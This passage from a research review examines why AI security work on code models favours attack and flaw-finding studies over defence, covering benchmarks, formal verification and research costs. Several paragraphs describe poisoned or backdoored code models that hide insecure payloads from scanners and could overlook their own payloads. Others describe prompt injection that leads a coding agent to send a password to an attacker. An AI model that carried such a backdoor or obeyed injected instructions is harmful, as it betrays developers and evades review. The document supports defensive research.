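This preference for attacks is common in AI security. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 16 reviews and found that 11 cited more attack papers than defence papers, by as much as 34 to 1. The most lopsided reviews each covered a single type of attack, so part of the imbalance comes from how reviewers define their subject. Even so, counting all papers on tool protection overstates the amount of defensive work, because the count includes papers about attacks.

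### Explanations with some evidence

None of the reviews involved asking researchers why they chose their subjects. The evidence shows that finding flaws is easier to measure and often cheaper to study, but it does not show that these advantages caused the imbalance.

Finding flaws produces results that people can count. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations received it, to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws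 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

VulnCheck meant this as criticism, since so few of the flaws had been fixed. But thousands of reported flaws are still a result that a company can show customers and the public. A developer who trains a model not to write such flaws can't produce a similar list, because the prevented flaws never existed.

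Proofs are an even clearer result. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. It used to be extremely slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to judge whether the model succeeded.

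Academic researchers also have more ready-made data for finding flaws in code than for testing whether coding tools write secure code. Wu, Li and colleagues list public datasets of code labelled for vulnerabilities, including BigVul, with 189,000 entries, and DiverseVul, with 349,000. The nine benchmarks of secure code generation that Wu, Ge and colleagues compare have between 71 and 1,345 tasks each. Such tasks take a lot of work to make. Wu, Ge and colleagues started with 326 scenarios, for which five security experts wrote or rewrote the tests, and ended up with 150.

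The large datasets are less valuable than their size suggests. Basic and Giaretta report that StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68 percent on BigVul but only 3 percent on PrimeVul, a more carefully labelled dataset. An easy experiment can thus produce a high score that does not hold up on better data, and the ease of getting such scores may have encouraged people to publish on detection.

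Research on finding flaws is also cheaper and needs less access to models than research on securing coding tools, especially research on poisoning. A researcher can test whether a model finds flaws just by sending it code. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, closed models that anyone could query for a fee, each appeared in 30 of the 57 detection studies. A researcher studying data poisoning has to train a model, and one studying it in pretraining has to start from scratch or from a partly trained model. Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch to study poisoning in pretraining, included people from a government institute and a leading AI developer.

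There is some direct evidence that cost and secrecy hold back research on related subjects. In 2023, Yao and colleagues found little research on how a model's design affects its safety, and attributed this partly to the cost of computing. They also found that secrecy around powerful models limited research on stealing a model's parameters. In 2024, Ji and colleagues complained that developers disclosed too little of their training data for outsiders to investigate whether better code models write less secure code.

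Cost explains only part of the shortage of poisoning research. It explains why so few experiments resemble the training of a large commercial model, but Schuster and colleagues trained their models in under a day on one graphics card, and fine-tuning a small open model is still cheap. Neither cost nor secrecy explains the smaller number of studies on secure code generation, since researchers can prompt a closed model to write a program and then test the program.

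For secure code generation, a better explanation may be that the leading benchmarks measure whether code works, not whether it is secure. Ji and colleagues observed that popular leaderboards ranked code models by tests such as HumanEval, and that the rankings affected how often people downloaded a model. A developer who made a model write more secure code could therefore expect no rise in the rankings, and the model might fall if its code then failed more tests. This was good evidence about developers' incentives in 2024, but it is weaker now that several security benchmarks exist and the Qwen Team, a model developer, has helped to write one. It also doesn't explain why academics prefer flaw-finding, because HumanEval doesn't measure that either.

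### Explanations that remain conjecture

Harm from poisoning is hard to attribute. There is no confirmed case in a released code model, and a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake, so companies and funders may see little reason to pay for research on it. A published vulnerability, by contrast, has an identifying number, a severity rating and an owner who wants it fixed.

The growth of research on prompt injection fits this idea, because attackers have used prompt injection against real coding tools. But coding agents also spread during the same period, so more people would have studied them even without attacks. Separating the two influences would require comparing research on agent risks that had caused incidents with research on similar risks that had not.

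Responsibility for insecure AI-written code is also split. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2024 that checking the code fell mainly to users, who differ in how much time and money they will spend on it. Large companies often have review processes that can catch insecure code, while small businesses may not. Ji and colleagues wanted model developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data, and toolmakers to build in security checks.

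This division of responsibility could weaken the incentive to fund research. A company that finds a flaw in its own product protects itself, but a model developer that pays for more secure output mostly protects its customers. Those customers often cannot tell which model writes safer code, and they cannot retrain a closed one. The argument is plausible, but Ji and colleagues did not measure whether divided responsibility affects research. Some developers do train for security, so customer demand or their own concern must give them some incentive.

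### Whether better flaw-finding makes up for the gap

A defender of the present balance could reply that finding flaws also protects people from insecure AI-written code. An SQL injection weakness is the same, and is repaired the same way, whether a person or a model wrote the code. Flaw-finding also improves the enormous amount of software that people wrote before code models existed. On this view, because the number of security researchers is limited, many of them should work on finding flaws.

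The reply is strong when the flaws are ordinary mistakes. Basic and Giaretta describe IRIS, a system in which a language model helps the static analysis tool CodeQL follow untrusted data through a program. IRIS detected 35 percent more vulnerabilities than CodeQL alone and reduced false alarms by 80 percent. In another study, using a language model to recheck warnings from the tool Semgrep raised the F1 score from 74 to 87 percent. Both studies used models that are now old. Formal verification could help even more, because a valid proof holds no matter who wrote the code.

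Someone still has to run the check, though. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024) describes experiments in which models could identify vulnerabilities in generated code when asked to review it, but still wrote unsafe code unless told otherwise. The choice of reviewer may matter as well. Basic and Giaretta cite a study in which advanced models repaired up to 60 percent of the insecure code that other models had written but did poorly at repairing their own code, a failing the study calls "self-repair blind spots". Even the newer agents that Sun and colleagues tested missed the specific error in their own code in almost a third of cases.

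Checking a program also requires a description of what it should do. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, does not show that only doctors can amend a patient's record. Someone has to state that rule before a tool can look for violations of it, and code models do worst on unstated rules like this one.

Checking the generated code is a weaker defense when an attacker has compromised the tool. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) explains how hidden instructions can lead an assistant to take harmful actions on the developer's machine. For example, an agent could send a password to an attacker and then write the requested function correctly. A scanner that examines the function would find nothing wrong, because the harm came from a command the agent ran, not the code it delivered.

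A good scanner may find the insecure code that a poisoned model writes, but repairing that code leaves the backdoor in the model. Attackers can also disguise the insecure code, or payload, as in the CodeBreaker attack. Basic and Giaretta report that in tests of CodeBreaker, the payloads escaped static analysis tools 92 percent of the time and language models about 75 percent of the time. In CodeBreaker's user study, nine of ten participants accepted at least one payload. Newer models detect many of these disguises, but attackers can devise others.

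The protection is weakest when the same poisoned model both writes and reviews the code, because an attacker could in principle train it to overlook its own payload. Wu, Li and colleagues list a similar threat to detection models, in which poisoned examples teach a model to miss a particular type of vulnerability. Basic and Giaretta found no in-depth research on how well poisoned language models detect or repair flaws, so this danger has hardly been measured, even though developers increasingly rely on models to write and review code.

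Using a reviewer from another developer makes it less likely that the reviewer and the coding agent share a backdoor. It does not prevent prompt injection, because both have to read the same files, and a hidden instruction in one of them could mislead both. In the attack on Cline, the agent that followed the attacker's instructions was sorting bug reports rather than writing code. An agent that looks for flaws in strangers' code is exposed in the same way, and if it can run commands, it needs the same protection as the coding agent it checks.
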